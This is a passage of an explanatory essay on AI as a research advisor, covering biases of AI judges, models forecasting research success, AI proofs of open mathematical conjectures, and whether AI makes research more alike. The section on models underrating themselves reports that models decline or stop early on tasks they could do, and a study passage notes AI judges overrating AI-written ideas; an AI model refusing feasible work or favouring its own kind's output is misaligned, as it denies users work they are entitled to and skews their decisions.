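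Scientists cared most about probability, which had a coefficient of 0.31 in the statistical model of their willingness to pursue an idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for likely ideas was strongest in biology and medicine. Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. They knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their answers. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, regardless of how highly they rated them.

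AI judges rated the same hypotheses, but their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. Scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the AI judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores widened the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. The judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 6.7 to 4.4 in the case of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although nothing in the scientists' ratings supported this.

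Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that seven models also avoided extreme scores when rating 277 machine-learning ideas for novelty from 1 to 5. None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category. GPT-5 also missed all 34 in the highest, where an advisor would need to look for the most original long shots. Yet GPT-5's written reasons covered most of the points human reviewers had made, so a well-argued assessment from a model is weak evidence that its score is right.

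AI models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect does not exist. In Bao and colleagues' data, researchers proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 91% of the cases where the researchers had proposed a null, none of the models did. Like the similarity of many models' ideas, this could narrow the advice a scientist receives. If a field has spent years refining an effect that is not real, checking whether the effect exists is one of the most valuable projects available, and an advisor that never suggests such checks will miss it.

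Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising in medicine and the social sciences, then fell after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their data cannot show whether AI caused the change. For example, researchers may have moved toward questions with more data, where null results are rarer.

#### Learning scientists' taste

Training removes much of this weakness. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on the scientists' ratings, then tested whether it could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. In biology, it picked correctly 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. For comparison, independent reviewers of the same conference papers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better.

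A model can therefore learn what scientists like without learning what will succeed. If scientists undervalue very novel work, as Boudreau and colleagues suspected, an advisor that copies their ratings will undervalue it too. The more closely the advisor matches those ratings, the more accurate it will look in tests like these.

### Predicting which method will work better

A stricter test compares predictions with experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, did better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

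Without this training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. The trained model, with a tool for searching earlier papers, was right 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs about language models to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right 49% of the time, compared with 64% for the trained system. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so they shared a view of which ideas were promising, but that view was no more accurate than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, averaged 60%.

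In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result from a much smaller model. They used public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, to build 11,488 pairs of methods. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on most of these pairs picked the better method in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-5, with no special training, did so in 61%.

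Both teams asked the AI models each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Random guessing would score 25%. A consistent but useless rule, such as always choosing the idea whose name comes first alphabetically, would score about 50%. GPT-5's 61% therefore shows some real ability, but consistency alone may explain GPT-4.1's 52%.

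#### How far the skill carries over

Both 77% figures probably overstate how well these systems would do on new ideas. Mule and colleagues kept test ideas out of the training set, but the two sets covered the same years and leaderboards, so the model could learn what tended to win in that period. On newer leaderboards from other areas, such as speech and chemistry, their trained models scored 49% at best and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores are higher than tossing a coin twice would give, but no higher than a rule would get by choosing consistently with no information about which idea is better.

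Their best result on Wen and colleagues' test pairs was more encouraging, at 67%. But the model that achieved it had largely stopped giving useful reasons, so a scientist who disagreed with its judgment would have little reasoning to dispute. For example, it sometimes chose an idea for being more recent when neither description contained a date.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. It picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs, or 64%. Flipping a coin once for each pair would do at least that well about one time in 12. The researchers then checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the system more likely to pick them, and it was about as accurate when the older method won as when the newer one did.

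*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. When models received lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, the rank correlation between their predictions and the actual results rose by 0.27. When the number of experiments they could run was fixed, these lessons increased the best improvement they found by 16%, and lessons from other settings increased it by 12%. Across 13 models, such lessons could help more than switching to a different model or allowing more time to reason. An AI advisor might therefore gain more from a laboratory's records of past experiments, including the failures, than from an upgrade to the model.

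### Ratings before and after the work

Most of these tests use ideas that somebody had already turned into a paper. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) instead followed ideas from proposal to result in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea written by either a human expert or an AI agent. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and a panel of 58 experts scored the finished projects without knowing whether a human or an AI had proposed them.

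Before the work was done, the AI ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the human ideas. Afterward, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell more, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward, with a correlation of −0.32. Each of these figures could easily be off by 0.4, and disagreement among reviewers would pull them toward zero even if the early scores had some value. Still, they give an advisor no reason to put much weight on how exciting a proposal sounds.

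The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the work was done, many assumed the method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, nearly all considered how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few had mentioned earlier.

Some AI proposals were also impractical to carry out as written. One relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six called for human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

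These reviewers considered what success would be worth but neglected the chance of achieving it, the reverse of the mistake Franzoni and Stephan saw in funding panels. The early scores were about 2 points too high for AI-written ideas and 0.6 too high for human ideas, so an advisor should shrink its estimates for AI-written ideas toward a lower average.

### Why some predictions succeed

| Study | What counts as correct | AI without special training | AI trained on past cases | Human experts |
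|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' preference | 60% (best of 19) | Not tested | 77% |
| Bao and colleagues | The scientist's own rating | 53–61% | 62–69% in biology | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues, all pairs | Benchmark results | 52% | 77% | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Benchmark results | Not tested | 64% | 49% |
| Mule and colleagues | Benchmark results | 61% | 77% | Not tested |

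The clearest difference is training on thousands of past cases with known answers, and a handful of examples is not a substitute. When Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences in the prompt, some models improved and others got worse, and many relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a researcher seemed to like. Human experts also have few examples to learn from. A scientist may see the outcomes of only a few dozen projects in a career and rarely learns what became of the ideas she rejected.

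A general tendency to approve also does less harm when a judge compares two ideas, because the judge does not have to set a threshold for approval. The biologist could therefore ask an advisor to rank several of her ideas instead of asking whether one is good. She should ask again with the order reversed and ignore any preference that changes.

Comparing two methods on one benchmark is also much simpler than choosing a research project. Both methods serve the same goal, so the judge can ignore how valuable that goal is. The biologist's long shot and her safe project differ in how valuable success would be as well as how likely it is. A model could be excellent at predicting benchmark results but unable to judge which benchmark is worth improving.

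Predicting what will soon become popular would not fill that gap. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a field's literature up to a cutoff date and checked whether later papers pursued the models' suggestions. An advisor that did well at this task could end up recommending whatever the field was going to do anyway, which is of little use to someone looking for a neglected approach.

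None of these studies shows that an expert or an AI system can pick out the best long shots. Most of the ideas with known outcomes came from published papers or leaderboards, so they had already worked well enough for someone to report them. Counting wins also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. If the projects an advisor likes succeed 6% of the time and the rest succeed 3% of the time, researchers would need to follow about 750 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. That may be possible for AI experiments that take a few hours, but hardly for two-year biology projects.

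Åstebro found that advance assessments could identify groups of independent inventions with better returns, which is the nearest thing to a favourable case. So assessors can distinguish among long shots to some degree when they can compare a new idea with a large file of similar ones. For the biologist's protein, an advisor with no such file should stay close to the base rate and move away only for specific reasons she can check.

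A large file can also go out of date. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 the same way, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%, and they suspect this was partly because its knowledge of research ended in 2021. Old failures could also make an advisor too pessimistic about problems that have since become easier to solve, as AI models have been about some famous open problems in mathematics.

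## Which track record counts when AI changes what can be solved?

An advisor that shrinks its estimates correctly can still mislead a researcher if its base rate predates a change in what can be solved. Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest example so far. In a LessWrong post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

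Suppose a mathematician had asked in May 2026 for the chance that somebody would settle a given problem on this list within a year. The estimate would have been less than 1% based on the long-run average, or 4% based on the best year on record. At the new pace, 32% of the problems would be settled in the first half-year and 32% of the rest in the second, so the chance is 1 − 0.68², or about 54%. An advisor that shrank an optimistic estimate of 30% to 2% would have made it much less accurate.

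The 54% figure depends on the pace lasting. The pace may slow, because the easiest problems on the list were probably solved first, or rise, because the models keep improving. The change does not seem to be confined to one kind of problem. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which some people suspected were AI's main strength, made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

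Asking experts instead of consulting the record would not have helped much. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they had still been possible, a step toward the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. One mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Just over six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

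### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The cycle double cover conjecture is that any graph without a bridge has a collection of loops that together pass along every edge exactly twice. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem had been open for at least 80 years, although press reports called it 50 years old.

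In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the conjecture. The work took just under an hour, with 64 copies of the model running in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is only about three pages long, and the argument has four steps:

1. A known result makes it enough to consider graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point.
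2. A theorem from the 1970s labels each edge with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the three labels at every point add up to zero (with 1 + 1 = 0).
3. The proof replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label. It chooses the pairs so that, at any point, each string appears either twice or not at all.
4. For each of the eight possible strings, the edges whose pairs include it now form separate loops. Every edge has two strings in its pair, so it lies on exactly two loops.

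Only the third step is new. Choosing suitable pairs around a single point is easy, and elementary linear algebra shows that the choices at the two ends of every edge can agree. Every older result the proof uses was in print by 1985, so someone could have found the proof at any time in the next forty years.

The long record of failure was therefore weaker evidence of the problem's difficulty than it seemed. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so its perceived difficulty can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He expects AI models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

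An advisor could add to this effect, as a hypothetical example shows. If 50 people work on a problem and each has a 0.1% chance of solving it in a year, the chance that somebody does is about 5%. If all but five leave because of the problem's reputation, the chance falls to 0.5%, although the problem is as hard as before. An advisor that treats the 0.5% as a measure of difficulty will discourage some of the remaining five, and the rate will fall further the next year.

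#### What the prompt told the model

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It forbids searching for whether the problem is open and adds "do not answer that it is open". It also tells the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up, though the model evidently needed far less time.

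Most of the prompt is about dividing the work. The agents should start from very different approaches, and most of them should not be told which approach is currently favoured. If too many converge on one idea, the agent in charge should move some to other ideas. It should also mark a route as blocked when the missing step is as hard as the conjecture, and have other agents look for flaws in every candidate proof. Similar instructions could have helped Kitcher's chemists, who all chose the X-ray method.

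Telling a model to assume that a proof exists can help it search, even though the assumption would be a bad forecast, because a false proof can be caught afterwards. This is Kitcher's distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it. If the conjecture is false, though, the model wastes its effort looking for a proof that cannot exist. One successful prompt is also not enough to establish how much the encouragement contributed, or how many other conjectures would remain unproved with the same prompt.

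### Models that underrate their own abilities

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, a commentary rather than a study, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that encouragement matters a good deal because models became able to solve long-standing problems before they learned that they could. He says they therefore often stop early or decline to try. He compares this to older models that, when asked to count to one hundred, would write the first ten numbers and skip to the end. DeepSeek-R1 called it impossible to write out by hand the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk puzzle, although a language model can easily generate a thousand moves.

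Goedecke expects models to stop underrating themselves as reports of AI discoveries enter their training data and turn up in their searches. He admits that it is hard to tell whether a model is underrating itself or correctly allowing for a limit on the length of its answers. Making a model more willing to try also doesn't ensure that it can succeed. A small model altered to stop refusing hard tasks attempted an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed about halfway through.

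Users' experience gives him some support. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who used AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to make the problems sound easier. But in *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, Mitra (2026) gave GPT-5.5 two open questions from his own papers on network algorithms, with the prompt rewritten to match one that had worked for OpenAI, and the model still failed.

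If Goedecke is right, a model can pass on an outdated base rate without calculating one, because it learned about unsolved problems mostly from text in which people failed to solve them. The tendency of AI judges to approve weak research plans doesn't correct for this, since a model can overrate a plan while underestimating the chance that anyone could solve the problem. When an attempt takes little effort, a researcher should ask the model to try the problem before asking how likely it is to be solved.

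### Success rates per attempt

Successes are easier to hear about than failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the amount of human help.

To test five AI models, Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. One of those four was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Anyone who had heard only about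 that proof would have expected Sol to do better.

Other tests give very different rates. Quanta Magazine reports two Google DeepMind tests on Erdős problems, and *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a DeepMind project on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. For OpenAI's October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems, 63% of them full solutions. Tao describes the First Proof project, in which mathematicians set problems they have already solved but not published.

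| Test | Problems | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 6% |
| DeepMind, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| First Proof, second batch, best of four systems | 10 | 7 | 70% |

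Much of the variation comes from how the problems were chosen. First Proof's problems all had short solutions. An AI model picked the number-sequence conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof, while Bloom chose his for their difficulty. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%, far above the rate in October.

Counts of AI successes can also be unreliable, because some of the problems may already have been solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 successes out of 700 sometimes credited to DeepMind's January project include answers that were already in the literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Barreto once announced a solution to an Erdős problem and learned within hours that Erdős had published one in 1977.

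#### Easy and impossible problems behind one average

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT-6 Astra on the conjectures repeatedly, often with larger budgets. It resolved five of the 68 at least once, two by proving them false. Of those five, it succeeded in all six attempts at one, all four at another, two of four at a third, and one of three at each of the other two. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and resolved none of them.

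The model could resolve a few of the conjectures but seems to have had almost no chance with most of them, so the 3% was not each conjecture's chance of being resolved. If the first few attempts fail, more attempts with the same model are unlikely to succeed, although a larger budget sometimes helps. The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each conjecture resolved, compared with about $10,000 in the original test.

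A newer model is a better reason to try again. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of the conjectures and GPT-6 Astra resolved two, so an advisor that has only a record of the older model's failure has almost no evidence about the newer one.

### Whose chances the rate describes

The 54% is the chance that anybody, using any amount of computing, resolves a famous problem within a year, while the 3% is the chance that one $300 attempt resolves a problem from a particularly hard set, so the two figures are consistent. A mathematician deciding how to spend her time needs to know which of these she is looking at.

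A company can also move on from its failures more easily than the mathematician can. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish whichever ones it solved. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000. With $3,000, the mathematician could make one attempt at each of ten hard problems. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, she has a 26% chance of solving at least one. If she cares about only one of the problems, spending the same $3,000 on it may raise her chance of solving it only slightly above 3%.

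A higher rate can even count against her project. At the new pace, there is about a 79% chance (1 − 0.68⁴) that somebody will settle a famous problem within two years. If she plans to spend two years on it without AI, somebody else will probably solve it first. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point.

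The payoff from solving a problem may have changed too. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than mathematicians can check, explain and absorb them. If so, another proof that nobody understands would be worth less than before, and a clear explanation of an existing proof could be worth more. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. An advisor that updated only the probability of a solution would miss any change in the solution's value and the difficulty of finding the right question.

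### How much carries over to other fields

Proofs are an unusually favourable case for AI. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively, so a model can easily discard thousands of wrong arguments and keep the one that works. But the biologist has to make the squirrel protein and wait for results in mice to learn whether it protects nerve cells. It would be a mistake to multiply her 3% chance by ten because mathematicians' odds have improved by that much or more.

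Part of her base rate could still be out of date. Suppose that in 49 of the 68 failed attempts behind it, nobody could make a stable protein, and in the other 19 the protein was stable but did nothing. New design tools could make the 49 failures irrelevant, but not the 19. If the tools double her chance of making the protein from 30% to 60%, and its chance of working is still 10%, her overall chance rises from 3% to 6%. The long shot would then need to be worth 10 ordinary results, instead of 20, to match her safe project.

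An advisor should therefore record why past projects failed. A failure caused by a missing tool stops being evidence against similar projects once the tool exists, but a failure that revealed something about nature still counts. Earlier attempts on the cycle double cover conjecture failed for a different reason, because nobody had combined the existing tools in the right way. AI may raise the odds of success for such projects in many fields, but it will be harder to tell whether it has done so outside mathematics, because few other fields have anything like Lean to check results.

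### Replacing an old rate

A common way to keep a base rate current is to give recent cases more weight. The advisor picks a half-life, and a case that is one half-life old counts half as much as a new one. Suppose that a list always contains 100 open problems, and that researchers resolved one a year for 34 years and then 32 in six months. The forecast for the next year depends heavily on the half-life:

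| Half-life | Chance that a given problem falls within a year |
|---|---|
| None (all years count equally) | 2% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 6 months | 30% |
| Latest six months only | 54% |

Giving recent results more weight works well when a rate changes gradually, but it reacts too slowly to a sudden change. Even with a half-life of six months, the estimate is little more than half the latest rate. The advisor should first check whether the old rate could have produced the new results. If problems were solved independently at a rate of four a year, the chance of solving 32 or more in six months would be less than one in a trillion trillion. One new idea can solve several problems at once, but no plausible amount of overlap would make the old rate fit these results.

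After rejecting the old rate, the advisor still doesn't know whether the new one will last, so it can average over scenarios. Suppose it gives a 75% chance that the current rate of 54% continues and a 25% chance that the rate falls to 10% a year because the easier problems have gone. Its forecast is then 0.75 × 54% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 43%. The weights are a judgment, but the researcher can see them and substitute her own.

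In most fields the evidence of a break will be weaker, and the advisor will only suspect that the average has moved. It should then shrink less, because uncertainty about the prior mean adds to the prior variance in the formula for the weight *w*. If the average in the biologist's first example could be off by about 2 in either direction, the prior variance would rise from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5. With a noise variance of 4, the weight would rise from 0.2 to 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56, and her estimate of 9 would shrink to 5.4 instead of 2.6.

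An advisor should also give the date of its evidence and name the events that would make its rate obsolete. To the mathematician, it could reply:

> From 1992 to 2025, fewer than 1% of famous problems like yours were solved each year. About a third were solved in the six months to December 2026, so I no longer use the older rate. I think there is roughly a 43% chance that somebody settles yours within a year, but a single $300 attempt of your own would be much less likely to succeed. In a September 2026 test on very hard problems, the best model scored 3%. If a stronger model has come out since, I would try it on your problem before relying on my figures.

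Instead of waiting for someone to publish a new rate, she could keep a short list of unsolved problems in her area, some slightly easier than the one she cares about and some about as hard, and try each new model on them with the same budget. If a model begins to solve the easier ones, she should reopen the projects she had set aside as hopeless. For the biologist, the equivalent sign would be a report that another laboratory had made a stable form of a protein very like hers. That would mean her 30% was too low, even if the advisor's figure for all 70 attempts had not changed.

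## Is AI making research more alike?

A new AI capability reaches every laboratory at about the same time. Researchers who update their estimates of which projects will succeed may therefore all turn to the same newly promising problems, even if each has good advice.

AI could make research more alike in three other ways. It could propose similar ideas to everyone who asks. It could filter ideas by the same standard, so that many laboratories drop the same ones. Or, even without giving advice, it could draw scientists to questions that suit AI tools, such as those with plenty of data. The evidence and remedies differ for each. For example, if scientists choose data-rich questions because AI makes them quick to answer, more varied suggestions from an advisor will not bring those scientists back to questions with less data.

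### Similar proposals

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI proposes similar ideas. Tang and Yang gave five language models sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea based on each set. Each model ran in five set-ups, and together they produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. One set-up was a single prompt, and another was a tournament in the style of Google's Co-Scientist. Tang and Yang asked for novelty in every set-up, and in one they demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before".

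To compare the ideas, Tang and Yang used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The distance between two texts *a* and *b* is then

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

which is 0 for texts with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. The table gives three of their comparisons.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: average distance between two ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
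| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cited at least one starting paper.

Using several AI products would help only a little. Ideas from two different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap in spread. Moving away from the starting papers doesn't guarantee variety either. The set-up with the most demanding instruction produced ideas furthest from those papers (0.382), but they had the narrowest spread of the five set-ups (0.541).

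About 90% of the AI ideas used a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. If the biologist asked such a system to improve her project on squirrel proteins, it would probably suggest another way to test the protein rather than something else to study.

#### Weaknesses of the measures

The average spread could drop by the same amount whether all the ideas became slightly more ordinary or only the strangest few disappeared. Suppose that 95 of 100 ideas are 0.554 apart on average, and the other five are unrelated to everything, including one another. The average distance is then 0.598, almost exactly the human figure. Replacing those five with typical ideas would lower it to 0.554, the AI figure. For a field that depends on long shots, losing those five would be much worse than a slight shift in all hundred.

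Some of the similarity could come from the format, since the AI systems wrote their ideas to a fixed structure and the human authors chose their own. The shared starting papers matter less. Each set of five papers produced about 19 ideas, but pairs of ideas from the same set make up only about 1.3% of all pairs in a typical area. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs were identical, this would explain less than a sixth of the gap.

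The comparison of distances favours the human papers, because a later paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps for a laboratory technique, and could be about almost anything. The AI systems had to build on all five.

Coverage of next year's topics is the least useful measure for judging long shots, because it counts the keywords that appear most often in the following year's papers. An advisor that sent researchers to neglected questions would score badly. The measure also favors the human papers, which came from the year whose topics they had to match. The score seems to depend on how many ideas are compared, since human coverage was 39.1% in the comparisons with three of the models but 14.2% in the one with GPT-5.4.

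GPT-5.4, the only large model of the five, had the narrowest spread, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. The other four had 8 to 35 billion parameters. However, Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from models trained to reason at length were as varied as those of human authors. Mathematics was the only one of the twelve fields where Tang and Yang did not find a narrower spread.

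### AI in grant proposals

Scientists can ignore an AI system's ideas, so we also need to look at the research they propose. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIH from 2021 to 2025. They combined about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, with about 131,000 public descriptions of funded grants.

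The study estimated how much of each abstract AI had written by comparing its vocabulary with that of older abstracts and of AI-rewritten versions of them. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023, and researchers fell into two groups, with estimates near zero for one and around 10–15% of the text for the other.

They then measured how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, and ranked it against other abstracts from that year. The table compares abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI use with those at the 25th.

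| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded grants | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from the grant so far | No clear difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers from the grant so far | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These figures compare each investigator's grants with one another, so they do not simply reflect a difference between bold and cautious scientists. Writing style does not seem to fully explain them either, because when Qian and colleagues had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the science, the abstracts stayed about as distinctive.

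The comparison still can't show that AI made the proposals more conventional, because an investigator might write her boldest proposal herself and use AI for a routine one. The percentile ranks also don't measure how much the whole set of grants has narrowed, since they could stay the same if every proposal moved toward the centre together.

It is not settled why the agencies differ. The study had only about 1,600 NSF proposals, compared with 4,100 for NIH, so it could more easily have missed an effect on NSF funding decisions. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the difference in publications, because that comparison used tens of thousands of grants from each agency. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward incremental projects that yield several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit this pattern, but they did not test this. Their explanation would be consistent with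 NIH's tendency to renew safer grants more often.

If they are right, human reviewers are adding to the effect, because AI-assisted proposals tend to be more conventional and NIH funds them more often. These grants have so far produced more papers, but not clearly more highly cited ones. Most of the grants are only a year or two old, though, and important work can take longer to gain citations.

### A shared filter

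There is less evidence about the effects of using AI to filter research. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), concludes that AI evaluators are still weak at assessing novelty. That weakness could narrow a field, depending on how people use the evaluators' scores.

If a laboratory uses an AI judge only to reject bad ideas, a judge that approves nearly everything hardly narrows the range of research. If the laboratory instead pursues the highest-scoring ideas, small biases that the judge applies to everyone's ideas can determine which ones are chosen. For example, Bao and colleagues found that AI judges preferred AI-written hypotheses when rating novelty.

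Suppose that half the ideas in a pool come from AI, that they are no better than the rest, and that the judge overrates them by one standard deviation of its scores. AI-written ideas would then fill about 87% of the top tenth. If those ideas are also more alike, as Tang and Yang found, selecting the top tenth would narrow research further. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens when real laboratories or funders use AI to screen ideas.

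### Questions that suit the tools

AI can also change a field's direction by making some questions much easier to answer than others. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) looks for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to chatbots, and found about 311,000.

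Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Some of this advantage could be because talented or well-funded scientists adopt AI sooner, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar.

Hao and colleagues compared batches of papers and found that the AI batches covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the non-AI batches. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields. AI papers were most common where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to how common AI papers were.

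Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than those that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds". Because researchers in these groups may not know of one another's work, some end up doing nearly the same research.

This is good evidence that research using AI clusters around certain questions, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Papers that share any method, such as X-ray imaging, would probably cover less ground than a random batch. And AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have reduced the overall range of topics by much unless they changed what everyone else studied. Most of the AI papers also predate chatbots. The pattern seems to have continued since 2023, but Hao and colleagues call that result preliminary.

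#### A tool that widened a field

Protein research is a counterexample. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. Until then, scientists needed slow, expensive experiments to determine a structure, which gave them a reason to keep working on proteins whose structures were already known.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold2, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, but they found no similar shift in early drug development. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimentally determined structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2.

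These results are consistent with those of Hao and colleagues if a tool's effect depends on where its data comes from. A tool that needs a large dataset draws people to questions that already have one. AlphaFold2 was trained on known protein structures and then predicted structures for proteins that had no known structure, which made neglected proteins easier to study. The biologist's squirrel protein could be one of them.

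AI can also make individual papers more original while making a field more alike. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top 10% for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, but only 5 points more likely to introduce new terms. If ten laboratories apply the same new AI method to the same disease, each paper may combine two subjects in an unusual way, but the ten papers will still resemble one another.

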